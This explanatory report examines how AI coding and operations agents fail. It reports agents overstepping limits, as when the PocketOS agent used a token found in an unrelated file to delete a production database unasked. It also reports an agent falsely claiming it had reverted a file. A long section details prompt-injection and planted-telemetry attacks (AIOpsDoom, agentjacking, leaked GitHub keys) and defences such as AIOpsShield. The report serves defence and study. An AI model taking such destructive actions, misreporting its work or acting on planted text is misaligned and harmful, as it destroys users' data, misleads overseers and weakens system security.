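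An agent can misjudge how far a command's effects reach. In one reported issue, a developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud infrastructure on Microsoft Azure for a 35-megabyte development dataset. The agent chose an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month without checking the size of the data or the price, and duplicated services the developer already had. The commands worked and targeted the right account. Six months later, the developer received a bill of $2,400 for an environment that should have cost roughly $30.

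Another issue, about a live service on Cloudflare's platform, also describes false reports of success. The developer had told the agent to add new code and leave existing code alone. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the system would not start. It then said that it had reverted the file and that no differences remained, but some did. The developer also found that the agent had added a storage library without checking that it worked on Cloudflare, which crashed production and forced an emergency rollback. A false report of this kind makes the original error harder to find, because the developer rules out the real cause and searches elsewhere.

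Al Hasan and Biswas count 189 incidents in a group that combines deception, fabrication and false assurance. The number of separate issues may be lower, since one issue can carry all three labels. They state that "deception" describes the agent's output and implies nothing about intent. An agent that reports a rollback as complete because the request returned no error would fit the label, even if it did not intend to mislead.

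The annotators rated 326 of the 547 failures as high or critical on a five-point severity scale, where "critical" means immediate and irreversible harm. Of the 547, 170 involved lost data.

### Why the counts give no failure rates

These figures can't show how often coding agents fail, because GitHub issues record only the tasks that went wrong badly enough for someone to complain, not all the tasks that agents attempted. Bug fixing and system setup together account for over 65% of the failures. That could mean that these tasks are unusually dangerous, or only that people give them to agents more often than other tasks. If so, a task with fewer reported failures, such as documentation, could still fail more often per attempt.

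Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that they cannot estimate the chance of failure for any task, so their data cannot establish their finding that the risk of catastrophic failure "scales directly" with the agent's autonomy. Their severity figures are better evidence because they compare failures only with other failures. About 65% of the bug-fixing failures and 68% of the setup failures were high or critical, while more than half of those in documentation and optimisation were milder. A failed task plausibly does more damage when the agent can change the system. But people may also be quicker to report a trivial fault in a document than in a bug fix, which would explain part of the difference.

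The sample also overrepresents Claude Code, which is popular and has a busy issue tracker, and includes few reports from companies that resolve incidents internally. The monthly number of failure labels rose from 47 in June 2025 to 100 in July and stayed near or above that level until at least December. More users would produce such a rise even if each agent became safer. The reports run only to January 2026 and don't consistently name the model, so they are weak evidence about the models companies use now.

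### Nine seconds at PocketOS

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which sells software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The founder, Jer Crane, posted the fullest account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, on the social network X the next day. Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* describes the incident from the perspective of Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database.

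The agent was Cursor, an AI code editor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On the afternoon of Friday 24 April, it was working on a routine task in the staging environment when it found that some login details were not the ones the system expected (a credential mismatch). Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database's files.

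The deletion required an API token, a string of characters that a program presents in place of a password. The agent searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in his Railway account, including the power to delete volumes. He writes that Railway did not warn him of this when he created it.

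The agent apparently assumed that the deletion would affect only staging. The direct evidence for this is the explanation it wrote when Crane questioned it afterwards, which may not describe what led to the action. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab mentions a check of which environment the volume belonged to, or explains how a staging task led the agent to a production volume's identifier. The identifier began with 3d2c42fb, which does not indicate whether the volume held test data or a company's live bookings.

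The agent then sent Railway's API a single volumeDelete request with that identifier. The API accepted the token and deleted the volume without requiring confirmation. Crane says this took nine seconds. The volume also held Railway's backups of the database, so the deletion removed them too, and the newest copy he could restore himself was three months old.

Someone who deleted the same volume through Railway's web dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum about another customer's loss around 13 April, a Railway employee explains that the 48-hour window covers only the dashboard. The employee quotes the API's documentation, which warns that the operation permanently deletes a volume and its data. An agent that had read that documentation before the call would have known it could not count on being able to undo the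 deletion.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, but the rental firms using PocketOS had no record of them. Crane restored the old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment system went on billing some newer customers who were missing from the restored database. In a post on Monday 27 April, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), Crane wrote that Railway had recovered the data. Railway also changed its API to delay every deletion by 48 hours.

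### Where the accounts differ

Some of the disagreement about PocketOS comes from the timing of the reports. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026) repeats Crane's statement that the deletion happened "yesterday afternoon" but gives no date. Crane's post, written on a Saturday, dates the deletion to 24 April, as does the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI.

The "30 hours" in many retellings refers to Crane's wait for Railway to tell him whether it could recover the data. He had waited more than 30 hours when he wrote his post. By then his customers were already working with the three-month-old backup, so their service was down for less than 30 hours, but the missing data was unavailable for about three days.

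Crane's post describes three months of reservations as gone, while Abdelwahab writes that the customer is back with "all their data". Both can be right, because the post describes Saturday and Railway recovered the data afterwards. PC Gamer's report that Railway found "a more recent backup" also fits. According to a reply in a later thread on Railway's forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, the recovery used a snapshot, a copy of the data at one moment. Anything saved between the snapshot and the deletion would be missing. None of these accounts gives the time of the snapshot, and Crane confirmed the recovery in a post of 27 April without saying that it was complete. PocketOS probably got back all or nearly all of its data.

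Railway and Crane also disagree about the backups. Crane wrote that the deletion had destroyed them and quoted Railway's documentation, according to which wiping a volume deletes all its backups. According to Abdelwahab, Railway keeps separate disaster copies at another site, and the deletion only made the backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard. Crane had no way to know this on the day. The agent had no information about these copies either, so the recovery does not make its decision more reasonable.

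PocketOS was also lucky that the agent deleted a volume, because Railway maintains safeguards against that. In the forum thread about DROP SCHEMA CASCADE, a database command that removes a group of tables and whatever depends on them, a customer had run the command on production by accident and asked for the same rescue. The customer was told that the two situations were very different. The customer's volume was intact, and the database had carried out a valid command. An agent with a database password could cause a loss as large as PocketOS's by running such a command, and Railway's snapshots might not help.

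Press reports describe other losses in less detail. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* covers an allegation that Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. That is about 466 files a second, too fast for someone watching the screen to prevent most of the damage. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and reportedly wiped a finished season.

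### Hallucination, disobedience or bad permissions

Crane blames Cursor and Railway, while Railway puts more weight on the agent's behaviour and the token. These explanations suggest different fixes.

The argument for calling this a hallucination rests on the agent's belief that the deletion would affect only staging. The belief was false, and as far as anyone has reported, nothing in the agent's evidence supported it. The agent treated it as fact by acting on it without a check or a warning. However, there is no record that the agent stated the belief before the deletion, and the volume, the token and the operation were all real. If hallucination means output presented as fact, an unspoken assumption is at best a borderline example, and it becomes a clear one only if acting on an assumption counts as presenting it as fact. Counting actions this way is reasonable for an operator, since a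 deleted database has the same effect whether or not the agent first wrote a false sentence about it.

Those who call it disobedience can point to the explicit safety rules in Crane's project and to a further rule, cited in the agent's account, against destructive or irreversible git commands unless the user requests them. Git tracks versions of code, and deleting a volume is not a git command, so the agent violated the rule's purpose more clearly than its wording. But it also took a credential from an unrelated file and deleted a volume that nobody had mentioned, which would have been wrong even if the volume had held only test data. The most common type of failure that Al Hasan and Biswas found, the constraint violation, covers similar behaviour. They mention another well-known example, in which an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze.

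However, "disobedience" suggests that the agent considered the rule and overrode it. It may instead have given the rule little weight while trying to finish the task, or failed to connect a rule about git with a request to a cloud API. What happened at PocketOS is compatible with all three explanations.

If the token had covered only web domains, Railway would have rejected the deletion, regardless of why the agent requested it. Abdelwahab writes that the token had the broadest access Railway offers. Narrower kinds existed, but Abdelwahab concedes that the process of creating a token did not make the right choice obvious. Crane complains that he could not limit a token by operation, environment or resource. By Abdelwahab's account, he is wrong about environments, because a customer can limit a token to one environment within a project. But none of the three kinds of token Abdelwahab lists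 can allow domain changes while blocking volume deletions. PC Gamer quotes Crane admitting that PocketOS made a mistake by keeping a production key on its computer.

According to Abdelwahab, deployment scripts had long used the same API on the same terms, so bad permissions do not explain why the agent attempted the deletion. A script that manages domains does not try to find a disk to delete, or search other files for a token when its own credentials fail. Broad access was tolerable for scripts but became dangerous once the program using it could choose its own next step.

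All three factors were probably necessary for the deletion. An agent that knew the volume held production data would probably not have deleted it. An agent that stopped to ask before any deletion would have done no harm, even with the false belief. If the token had been limited to staging, the call would have failed despite both mistakes. Arguing over which factor was the real cause is therefore unlikely to be productive, but an operator can rely on some fixes more than others. A token that cannot delete production volumes would prevent this deletion on every run, whereas a better model or a clearer rule would only make such a deletion less likely.

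### When to act and when to ask

A five-minute question to Crane would have prevented the deletion. But an agent that asks before every step is of little use overnight, so operators need a way to decide which actions the agent should ask about.

Let *p* be the chance that an action is right, *B* the benefit of acting at once instead of asking first, and *L* the loss if the action is wrong. Asking serves as the baseline and counts as zero. On average, acting is then worth

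*pB* − (1 − *p*)*L*

This is positive when *pB* + *pL* is greater than *L*. The agent should therefore act only if

*p* > *L*/(*B* + *L*)

For PocketOS, suppose that acting at once saves five minutes and a wrong deletion loses 30 hours, or 1,800 minutes. The agent should act only if *p* is above 1,800/1,805, about 99.7%. At that threshold, a thousand such actions would save about 83 hours and lose the same amount through about three wrong deletions. The 30 hours is a round figure based on Crane's wait. If the loss is instead the three days during which the data were missing, the threshold rises to about 99.9%.

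This is Kalai and colleagues' benchmark scoring rule applied to actions, with *L*/*B* as the penalty for a wrong answer. A benchmark that reflected the decision at PocketOS would give one point for a right deletion and deduct 360 for a wrong one.

The threshold depends far more on the action than on the agent:

| Action | Saved by not asking (*B*) | Lost if wrong (*L*) | Act only if *p* is above |
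|---|---|---|---|
| Restart one copy of a service | 5 minutes | 2 minutes | 29% |
| Roll back a release that is easy to restore | 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 75% |
| Delete a production volume | 5 minutes | 30 hours | 99.7% |
| Delete a production volume when the engineer takes 45 minutes to answer | 45 minutes | 30 hours | 97.6% |

The times are illustrative, but the pattern holds for any plausible values. The best models now reach 87% accuracy on diagnosis. An agent with that accuracy could reasonably restart a service or try the rollback, if it is equally reliable about the target and the effects, but it should not delete the volume, even when the engineer is slow to answer. The table also shows that an undo window lowers the threshold for the deletion, from 99.7% to 75% if Railway's new 48-hour delay reduces the loss from 30 hours to 15 minutes of disruption.

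The formula treats a 30-hour loss as 360 times as bad as a five-minute delay, but a small company might permanently lose customers after an outage that long, which would raise the threshold. It also assumes that asking an engineer leads to the right decision, although the engineer can approve a bad command. *L* should be an average over all the ways the action can go wrong. If only one wrong deletion in ten removes something important and the rest cause no loss, the average loss is three hours and the threshold is 97.3%.

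Instead of acting or asking straight away, the agent can check. Suppose that a query takes half a minute and shows for certain which environment a volume belongs to, and that the agent asks an engineer if the volume belongs to production. Checking is then worth *pB* minus half a minute. With the PocketOS figures, this beats asking straight away whenever *p* is above 10%, and it beats acting straight away unless *p* is above about 99.97%. At almost any level of confidence, then, the agent should look up the target first. Few real checks are completely reliable, and this one would not reveal that the backups are on the same disk, but half a minute is so little compared with the loss that even a mediocre check would be worth making.

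Agents cannot safely apply the threshold using their own estimates, because a mistaken target distorts *L* as well as *p*. An agent that mistakes its target for a test disk might estimate the loss at ten minutes. The threshold would then be 67%, and an agent 90% sure of its plan would go ahead. The operator can avoid this by setting *L* in advance for each kind of operation, based on the most valuable thing the agent's credentials would let it destroy. At PocketOS that was the production database, even though the task was in staging.

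## Manipulation through logs, tickets and other outside text

The PocketOS agent acted on its own false assumption about a volume, with no attacker involved. An outsider who can put text where an agent will read it can deliberately mislead the agent, and can choose a falsehood that leads it to weaken the system's security.

### Why a model has no firm boundary between data and instructions

A language model receives one sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text. The program around the model builds this sequence from the operator's instructions, the alert, the tool descriptions and the results of earlier tool calls. Markers show where each part starts, but they are tokens too, and the model processes the whole sequence in the same way to predict the next token. Developers train models to give the operator's instructions more weight than text in a tool result, which makes a model less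 likely to follow an instruction in a log but doesn't rule this out.

Databases have a similar weakness called SQL injection, named after SQL, the language of database commands. If a program mixes a visitor's text into a command, the visitor can type a command into a form field and the database will run it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which pass the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never treats it as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that language models may never have an equally complete fix, because they don't distinguish between data and instructions.

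### Why an operations agent must read outsiders' text

An agent that diagnoses faults can't simply avoid reading text from strangers. A web server typically records the web address a visitor requested and the name of the visitor's browser, and the visitor's computer can set both to anything. A failed login often leaves the attempted username in the log. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) points out that the names of stored files and the parameters of requests also come from whoever makes the request. A cloud provider that keeps accurate records therefore passes an attacker's words to every program that reads the logs.

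Agents also read support tickets, issue reports on code-hosting sites, web pages about error messages and software package descriptions. An attacker can write more in a ticket than in a log field, which may hold only a sentence or two. But a person may read the ticket first, while few people read thousands of logged failed requests line by line.

### Orders, forged entries and false solutions

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker changes what a model does by planting text in material it reads. Ordinarily, the text gives the model an order. Pasquini and co-authors identified a less obvious form, which they call adversarial reward-hacking. Reward hacking occurs when an AI system finds a shortcut that satisfies its objective without achieving what its designers wanted. In the adversarial version, the attacker supplies the shortcut by planting a false diagnosis with a plausible fix, which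 the agent adopts as the solution to its task.

Both forms differ from log injection, which is much older than language models and exploits the format of the log.

| Attack | What the outsider plants | Example in the web shop |
|---|---|---|
| Classic log injection | Characters that forge, break or cut off log entries | A username contains a line break, so one failed login appears as two entries, and the second describes an event that never happened. |
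| Ordinary indirect prompt injection | An order to the model | A support ticket tells the agent to drop its task and send customer records to an outside address. |
| Adversarial reward-hacking | A false cause and a matching repair | An error record blames the payment software's current version and recommends an older one with a known security hole. |

An attacker can deliver the false diagnosis by telemetry injection, which means getting a system to record text the attacker chose in its own telemetry. A filter that removes line breaks or enforces a strict log format would stop the forged login in the table, but not the false diagnosis, because that sentence is inside a valid field of a genuine record.

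### From a failed request to a harmful repair

In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (2025 preprint; USENIX Security 2026), Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues tested how far an ordinary visitor could get with this method. Their attacker has no special access and does not know which model or agent the company uses, which inputs the system records or whether a person approves repairs. The attacker can use the public website or API and look up public information, such as the type of web server. The target must have an operations agent, a public interface and at least one kind of telemetry record that includes visitor input.

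The attack relies on errors because engineers want details of failures in their logs. A request for a page or user that doesn't exist will often leave the visitor's text in an error record. The researchers' tool, AIOpsDoom, lists the places where an application accepts input and sends each one requests with the planted text in different fields. In one run against SocialNet, a test application that imitates a social network, 120 requests produced 29 records containing the planted text.

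The flood of failed requests can also trigger the alert that starts the agent. The attacker then controls both the symptom the agent investigates and an explanation for it.

The planted text gives a cause that fits the symptom and recommends a repair that fits the cause. In the paper's worked example, the text attributed the "page not found" errors to a web server that did not support the site's encryption settings. It recommended an upgrade from an outside software source, which an attacker could use to install code. The agent examined three metrics, found this explanation in the web server's logs, and then looked at the traces. Its final diagnosis repeated the false cause and the harmful repair.

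A record of a failed request has no legitimate reason to contain repair advice, so an engineer would probably be suspicious of any that appeared there. Pasquini and colleagues attribute the agent's trust in the planted advice to its drive to complete the task. The agent has to submit a cause and a repair, and it can take both from the planted text with little effort. The anchoring that Riddell and colleagues found in failed investigations may also contribute.

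The agent also made the false diagnosis more convincing by looking up and including the web server's exact version, which the planted text had not mentioned. Pasquini and colleagues observed that agents often add such details. An engineer who checks the version will find it correct and may take this as a sign that the agent investigated properly, so the added detail can make a human reviewer more likely to approve a false repair.

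This kind of error is not a hallucination as defined earlier, because the agent's evidence supports the diagnosis. The cited log entry exists, so checking for it would not reveal the error. Bilal and colleagues propose checking whether metrics, logs and traces are consistent with each other, but they warn that sources can agree and still be wrong. In this attack the sources would largely agree despite the false explanation, because the failed requests really happened and appear in both the metrics and the logs.

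### What 180 simulated attacks found

The researchers ran the attack in AIOpsLab, the simulated environment described earlier, using its three applications, two types of agent and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The ReAct agent follows the ReAct workflow that Riddell and colleagues tested, while the Flash agent adds workflow supervision and can draw on past failures. In each trial, the attacker tried to add an untrusted software source, downgrade a service to a vulnerable version or weaken a security setting. The attack succeeded in 90% of 180 trials, which covered all 36 combinations of application, agent, model and goal five times each.

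| What varied | Success rate of the attack |
|---|---|
| Application | SocialNet 97%, AstronomyShop 92%, HotelReservation 82% |
| Agent | ReAct 91%, Flash 89% |
| Model | GPT-4o 96%, GPT-4.1 84% |
| Attacker's goal | Downgrade 93%, software source 88%, weaker setting 88% |

HotelReservation was the hardest target because an attacker could place text only in the request URLs recorded in traces. URLs encode spaces and punctuation as other characters, which garbled the planted text. AstronomyShop produced a lot of telemetry that visitors could not influence, so the agent was less likely to read a tainted record.

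Attacks failed more often against the newer model, but not often enough to protect a company. Even against the Flash agent with GPT-4.1, 82% of the attacks succeeded. When this agent ran on a schedule instead of in response to an alert, the attack still worked in 11 of 15 runs.

A "success" here means that the agent's proposed repair matched the attacker's goal, not that anyone broke into the application. A company that requires approval could still stop the repair. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, judged whether the repairs matched, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 judgments they checked by hand. Their breakdown of failures lists 20 failed runs, while a 90% success rate implies 18, but the difference doesn't affect the conclusion.

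The absence of a real fault probably matters more. The applications were healthy, so the only alternative to the planted explanation was the correct one, that somebody was sending bad requests. If the web shop had released a faulty version 42, the agent would also have found evidence of that, and the planted text might have been less persuasive. However, attackers can choose a time when the applications are healthy and create the symptom themselves, so the experiment is a fair test of that strategy.

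### Why ordinary injection did worse

Pasquini and colleagues repeated the attack with ten widely published prompt injections, using the combination of application, agent and model that was easiest to attack. None of them worked. The agent recognised the text as malicious in 54% of runs, ignored it in 43%, and ran out of steps in the rest. With about 30 runs, the true success rate could still be up to roughly 10%.

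The comparison also favours the tailored attack because some of the published phrasings are requests for a chatbot to play a role or help with a novel, which make little sense in a server log.

Injections can be more effective when worded differently. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) gave GPT-4o mini, a small older model, synthetic security logs and asked it to classify, summarise or respond to each entry. Each test had 120 entries that recorded attacks, with text planted in a field the attacker controls. When the text was a plain order to ignore its instructions, the model never classified an attack as harmless. When the text was written as a note from a security administrator, the model misclassified 68% of the attacks. Text that imitated the end of the log and then gave a verdict of harmless distorted 96% of the summaries, usually because the model left out the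 attack or played it down. Pasquini's ordinary injections may therefore have failed because they were crudely worded, so their failure does not show that a company's agent will ignore every order in a log.

Prompt injection detectors missed most of the false diagnoses. Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard 2 flagged none of them, and a research system called DataSentinel caught 15%. None of the three raised false alarms. These detectors look for text meant to take control of a model, but a false diagnosis resembles the technical explanations that an operations agent routinely reads.

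### AIOpsShield: removing outsiders' text from telemetry

Pasquini and colleagues' own defence, AIOpsShield, removes everything a visitor could have written, whether malicious or harmless, before the agent reads it. This is feasible because software writes most log entries from fixed templates, so a program can separate the fixed words from the values that visitors supply.

Before the agent goes into service, AIOpsShield finds out where visitors' text ends up:

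1. It lists the places where the application accepts input. Engineers can add any that it misses.
2. It sends requests to each of them, as the attack tool does, but with a harmless marker in place of the planted text.
3. It searches all the logs, metrics and traces for the marker. Any field that contains it is one that an outsider can write to.
4. A language model writes a pattern that recognises each kind of tainted record and labels its fields. Software tests the pattern on several random strings and asks for a new one if it fails. The researchers also recommend a manual check.

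When the agent later requests telemetry, AIOpsShield compares each record with the patterns and replaces the untrusted values with placeholders. A login error might then show "User 12" in place of a username or an attacker's message. The same value always receives the same placeholder, so the agent can still see that one user caused a thousand errors. Engineers can still access the original records.

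AIOpsShield produced 84 patterns for SocialNet, 12 for HotelReservation and 132 for AstronomyShop. When the researchers repeated their attacks, none succeeded, but the patterns came from the same tool that carried out the attacks. An attacker who finds an input that the tool missed could still get text through. A new software release can also add log messages that match no existing pattern, so a company would need to repeat the setup as its software changes. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that some telemetry may have no structure for a pattern to capture, and that AIOpsShield does not cover text from sources other than telemetry.

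### Whether diagnosis can do without users' text

AIOpsShield is practical only if an agent can usually diagnose faults without knowing what users wrote. To test this, the researchers ran the Flash agent with GPT-4.1 three times on each of 12 AIOpsLab tasks, without an attack. The agent completed 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 of 36 with it, a difference too small to be meaningful.

This test could hardly have revealed a problem, though, because all 12 tasks involve either a wrong network port or a missing database user, and neither fault depends on what a visitor typed. The agent also failed five of the tasks every time, with or without AIOpsShield, so those 15 runs could not have shown a drop in performance.

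Some faults cannot be diagnosed without the user's text. If version 42 of the web shop's checkout crashed whenever a customer's surname contained an apostrophe, the failed requests would contain the surnames, but the agent would see only placeholders and could not spot the pattern. If a release broke the link to one page, the agent could tell that thousands of requests had failed for the same address, but not which address. An engineer could still diagnose these faults from the original logs, but it would take longer.

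Security work is a harder case, because an attempted SQL injection is often visible only in the text that the attacker sent. Pandey and Bhujang's logs contain many attacks of this type. A tool that hid the text would protect the agent from manipulation but also hide the evidence. Support tickets have the same problem, because almost everything in them comes from the user. Pandey and Bhujang tried milder defences, such as labelling fields as untrusted, filtering suspicious phrases and restricting the model's answers. The strongest of these reduced the average success rate of their manipulation attacks from 26.6% to 11.8%.

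The premise therefore seems sound for faults in configuration, capacity and networks, but weak for faults caused by particular inputs. A company could give the agent masked telemetry by default and leave the original text to engineers, but it would then automate less of the work in cases where users' text matters.

Masking text also doesn't stop an attacker who manipulates numbers. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that chooses software libraries by their recorded success rates. An attacker falsely reports failures for a secure library and successes for a malicious one, so the agent starts recommending the malicious one. The paper suggests checking whether a single source contributes most of the bad results. A similar check could help an operations agent notice that one visitor is causing a sudden rise in errors.

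### What has changed with the models of 2026

Companies now use more capable models than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but research on operations agents still relies on results from those older models. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), for example, cites Pasquini and colleagues as its evidence that planted telemetry can lead an agent to compromise its own system.

The best evidence on newer models concerns other kinds of manipulation. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) built offline simulations of 96 reported incidents, both attacks and accidents. Nearly all the simulations had a control version without the suspected cause. In an injection case, for example, the control replaced the attacker's text with neutral text of the same length. Five models each ran every version three times, and software then checked the simulated system for harm.

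| Model | Harm with injected instructions | Harm with malicious or altered components | Harm with no attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7% | 49% | 20% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9% | 73% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 62% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22% | 62% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28% | 67% | 29% |

In the controls, the models caused harm in at most 1% of sessions overall. Injected instructions led to less harm than ordinary hazards for every model, although the difference for DeepSeek was only one percentage point.

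Twelve of the simulations reproduced published injection attacks on commercial products, and these led to harm in 2 of 180 sessions. The injected text reached the model in only 108 of the 166 sessions with a log, which partly explains the low rate. Newer models also seem to resist such attacks better. When Wang and colleagues adjusted eight of the simulations and ran them again, five of the attacks worked on the older GPT-4.1 mini, while between zero and four worked on each of the five current models.

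The results are much worse for components, which are add-ons or outside tools that an agent uses. The attacker hides a harmful step in a component's setup instructions, description or code. GPT-5.6 Luna ran one malicious add-on's installer in all three sessions. Some components do harm as soon as an agent calls them, whatever their descriptions contain, so the high rates don't measure only how often agents were persuaded.

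Both an add-on's setup instructions and adversarial reward-hacking make the harmful step look like part of the job the user assigned. A model can be very good at rejecting orders that conflict with its task and still accept a harmful step that appears to complete it. Low success rates for ordinary injection are therefore weak evidence that current models would reject a false diagnosis in a log. However, newer models are better at diagnosis, which might help them notice that the planted cause doesn't fit the other evidence. Repeating Pasquini's experiment on current models could settle whether they would reject the false diagnosis.

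### Demonstrations on coding agents

The closest recent parallel is "agentjacking", an attack that the company Tenet Security demonstrated in 2026. Many websites use Sentry, a service that collects error reports. A website's public code contains a Sentry credential that lets any visitor's browser submit a report but not read existing ones (The Hacker News, 2026). An attacker can use this credential to submit a false report formatted to look like Sentry's own guidance. When a developer asks a coding agent to fix unresolved errors, the agent retrieves the report and can run the commands in it.

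Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* quotes Tenet's argument that a developer could check whether a report came from a real crash, but the agent cannot. This is too strong as a general claim, because an agent with access to the application's logs could look for the crash there. But it would have to do so without being asked, and Pasquini's agents rarely questioned the planted text.

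Mozilla's security researchers showed that an error message from a software package can lead an AI coding agent to fetch harmful code. In their demonstration, described in Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* (2026), the package fails on first use and displays an error message with a setup command to run. The agent runs the command, which fetches the code from the attacker's server. Because the package doesn't contain the harmful code, neither the agent nor a human reviewer could have found it there beforehand. The researchers recommend that agents show users what a command will actually execute.

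Other demonstrations targeted agents that review code automatically. According to Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*, Aonan Guan and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University planted text in the titles, descriptions and comments of proposed code changes and problem reports on GitHub. Agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub then exposed API keys or access tokens. In some configurations, submitting a proposed change was enough to start the agent, so the victim didn't have to do anything. Anthropic rated the weakness in its agent 9.4 out of 10 for severity.

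Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) reports similar tests by Elad Meged of Novee Security on the public code repositories of three AI vendors. Meged argues that injection only delivered the attack and that the real flaw was in the program around the model. One part of the program approved a command because it looked safe, and another published the output by default. Each decision seemed reasonable, but together they leaked secrets. Anthropic fixed each problem Meged reported, and he then found another route.

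These demonstrations show that outside text can steer agents that hold live credentials, but they don't show how often criminals succeed.

### How often real attackers have done it

The catalogue behind Wang and colleagues' simulations suggests that publicly reported attacks are rare so far. It includes 199 incidents from January 2025 to October 2026 that Wang's team considered suitable for simulation. In 89 of them, researchers demonstrated an attack on a real product, and 76 of these were prompt injections. Another 72 incidents caused harm in actual use. Only two of those were prompt injections, and 62 had no attacker.

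Companies that deploy agents will therefore probably see more accidents like the one at PocketOS than injections, at least for now. Only two of the 199 incidents come from cloud operations, too few to show much about dedicated operations agents, and one of those two involved untrusted instructions. Coding agents, which may hold production credentials, account for 67 of the incidents.

The true number of attacks could be higher, because the catalogue contains only public reports and a company may not recognise adversarial reward-hacking. If an agent downgraded the payment software because of a planted log entry, the company's records would show an ordinary repair with a sensible explanation. An investigator would have to trace that explanation back to one failed request among thousands. Attackers may also have had little reason to target operations agents while few companies let the agents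 act alone, but more companies are now doing so.

### Can anyone fix prompt injection?

David C says it may never be possible to fully prevent this kind of manipulation. A "confused deputy" is a program with high privileges that an attacker tricks into misusing them. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises companies to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks. A language model may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

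Models have clearly become better at resisting injected instructions, which supports the case for training as a defense. Plain orders to ignore earlier instructions now fail even against GPT-4o mini, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused no harm in 138 sessions with injected instructions. If that trend continues, ordinary injection could fail too often to be worth an attacker's time.

But a low success rate protects a company less than it seems to, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *q* and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

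1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

At a success rate of 2 in 180, or about 1.1%, a hundred independent attempts would have a 67% chance of at least one success. Repeating the same text would have a lower chance, because real attempts are not independent and a model that rejects a text once will probably reject it again. Failed attempts can also reveal the attacker, so David C recommends monitoring failed tool calls. Pasquini's agent identified more than half of the ordinary injections as malicious.

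Others expect system design to contain the problem without a perfect model. David C cites work by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich as an early example. One such approach tracks which data came from an untrusted source and limits what that data can influence. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, defences that track data this way prevented all harm in 141 sessions. When the researchers adapted the attacks to the defence, 3 of 62 sessions ended in harm. Defences that mainly instruct the model or label untrusted text allowed harm in 26 of 198 sessions, and 21 of those 26 were on Gemini and DeepSeek. The comparison is rough because the defences faced different incidents, but it favours controls outside the model.

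Pasquini and colleagues doubt that this kind of design carries over easily to operations. An assistant that books a meeting can settle its plan before it reads any email, but an agent that diagnoses a fault has to choose its next step from what the logs contain, including text written by outsiders. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026) recommends treating telemetry as data and isolating instructions from it. This is sensible, but it leaves open how an agent can learn from the data without being misled by it.

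David C mentions a rule from an online discussion that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Applied strictly, this would make an operations agent useless. After reading a log entry that contains text from an anonymous visitor, the agent could do only what an anonymous visitor can do, so it could not roll back the checkout service, for example. The rule becomes workable if a filter removes visitors' text before the agent reads the logs, as AIOpsShield does, or if the program that reads the logs can only request repairs from a short approved list.

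Even a perfect boundary between data and instructions would not stop adversarial reward-hacking. A parameterised query prevents a database from running a visitor's text as a command, but the database will still store a false address if the visitor enters one. In the same way, a model that never followed instructions in a log could still base its diagnosis on a false explanation there, because its job requires it to draw conclusions from logs. To reject the explanation, the agent would need information about who could have written it, or evidence against it. In the web server example, it could have requested a few pages that do exist. The application had no fault, so these requests should have succeeded, providing evidence against the claim that the server was causing the errors.

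## What an agent's explanation of its decision can show

The agent that Pasquini and colleagues attacked supported its false diagnosis with a real log entry and the web server's correct version number. An engineer who asked why it recommended the repair would have received a detailed, plausible and wrong answer. How far she should rely on an explanation depends on which of four things the word refers to: the record of what the agent did, the evidence it cites, the reasons it states or the computation that produced its choice.

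The record lists each tool call with its time, parameters and result, and the program around the model can write it automatically. The cited evidence is the log lines, metrics and releases that the agent points to. The stated reasons are the model's sentences connecting this evidence to an action, including its chain of thought (the text many models write before they answer) and any account it gives later. The computation is the arithmetic the model uses to select each token. It involves billions of numbers, and engineers can't simply read a reason from them, but they can change the model's input and see whether its choice changes.

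| Kind of explanation | In the web-shop rollback | How an engineer can check it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | At 14:12 the agent requested a rollback of checkout to version 41, and the server accepted. | Compare it with the server's own log. | Why the agent chose a rollback |
| Cited evidence | The checkout logs contain errors about a missing discount field, all from after the release. | Search the logs. | Whether the agent relied on these errors |
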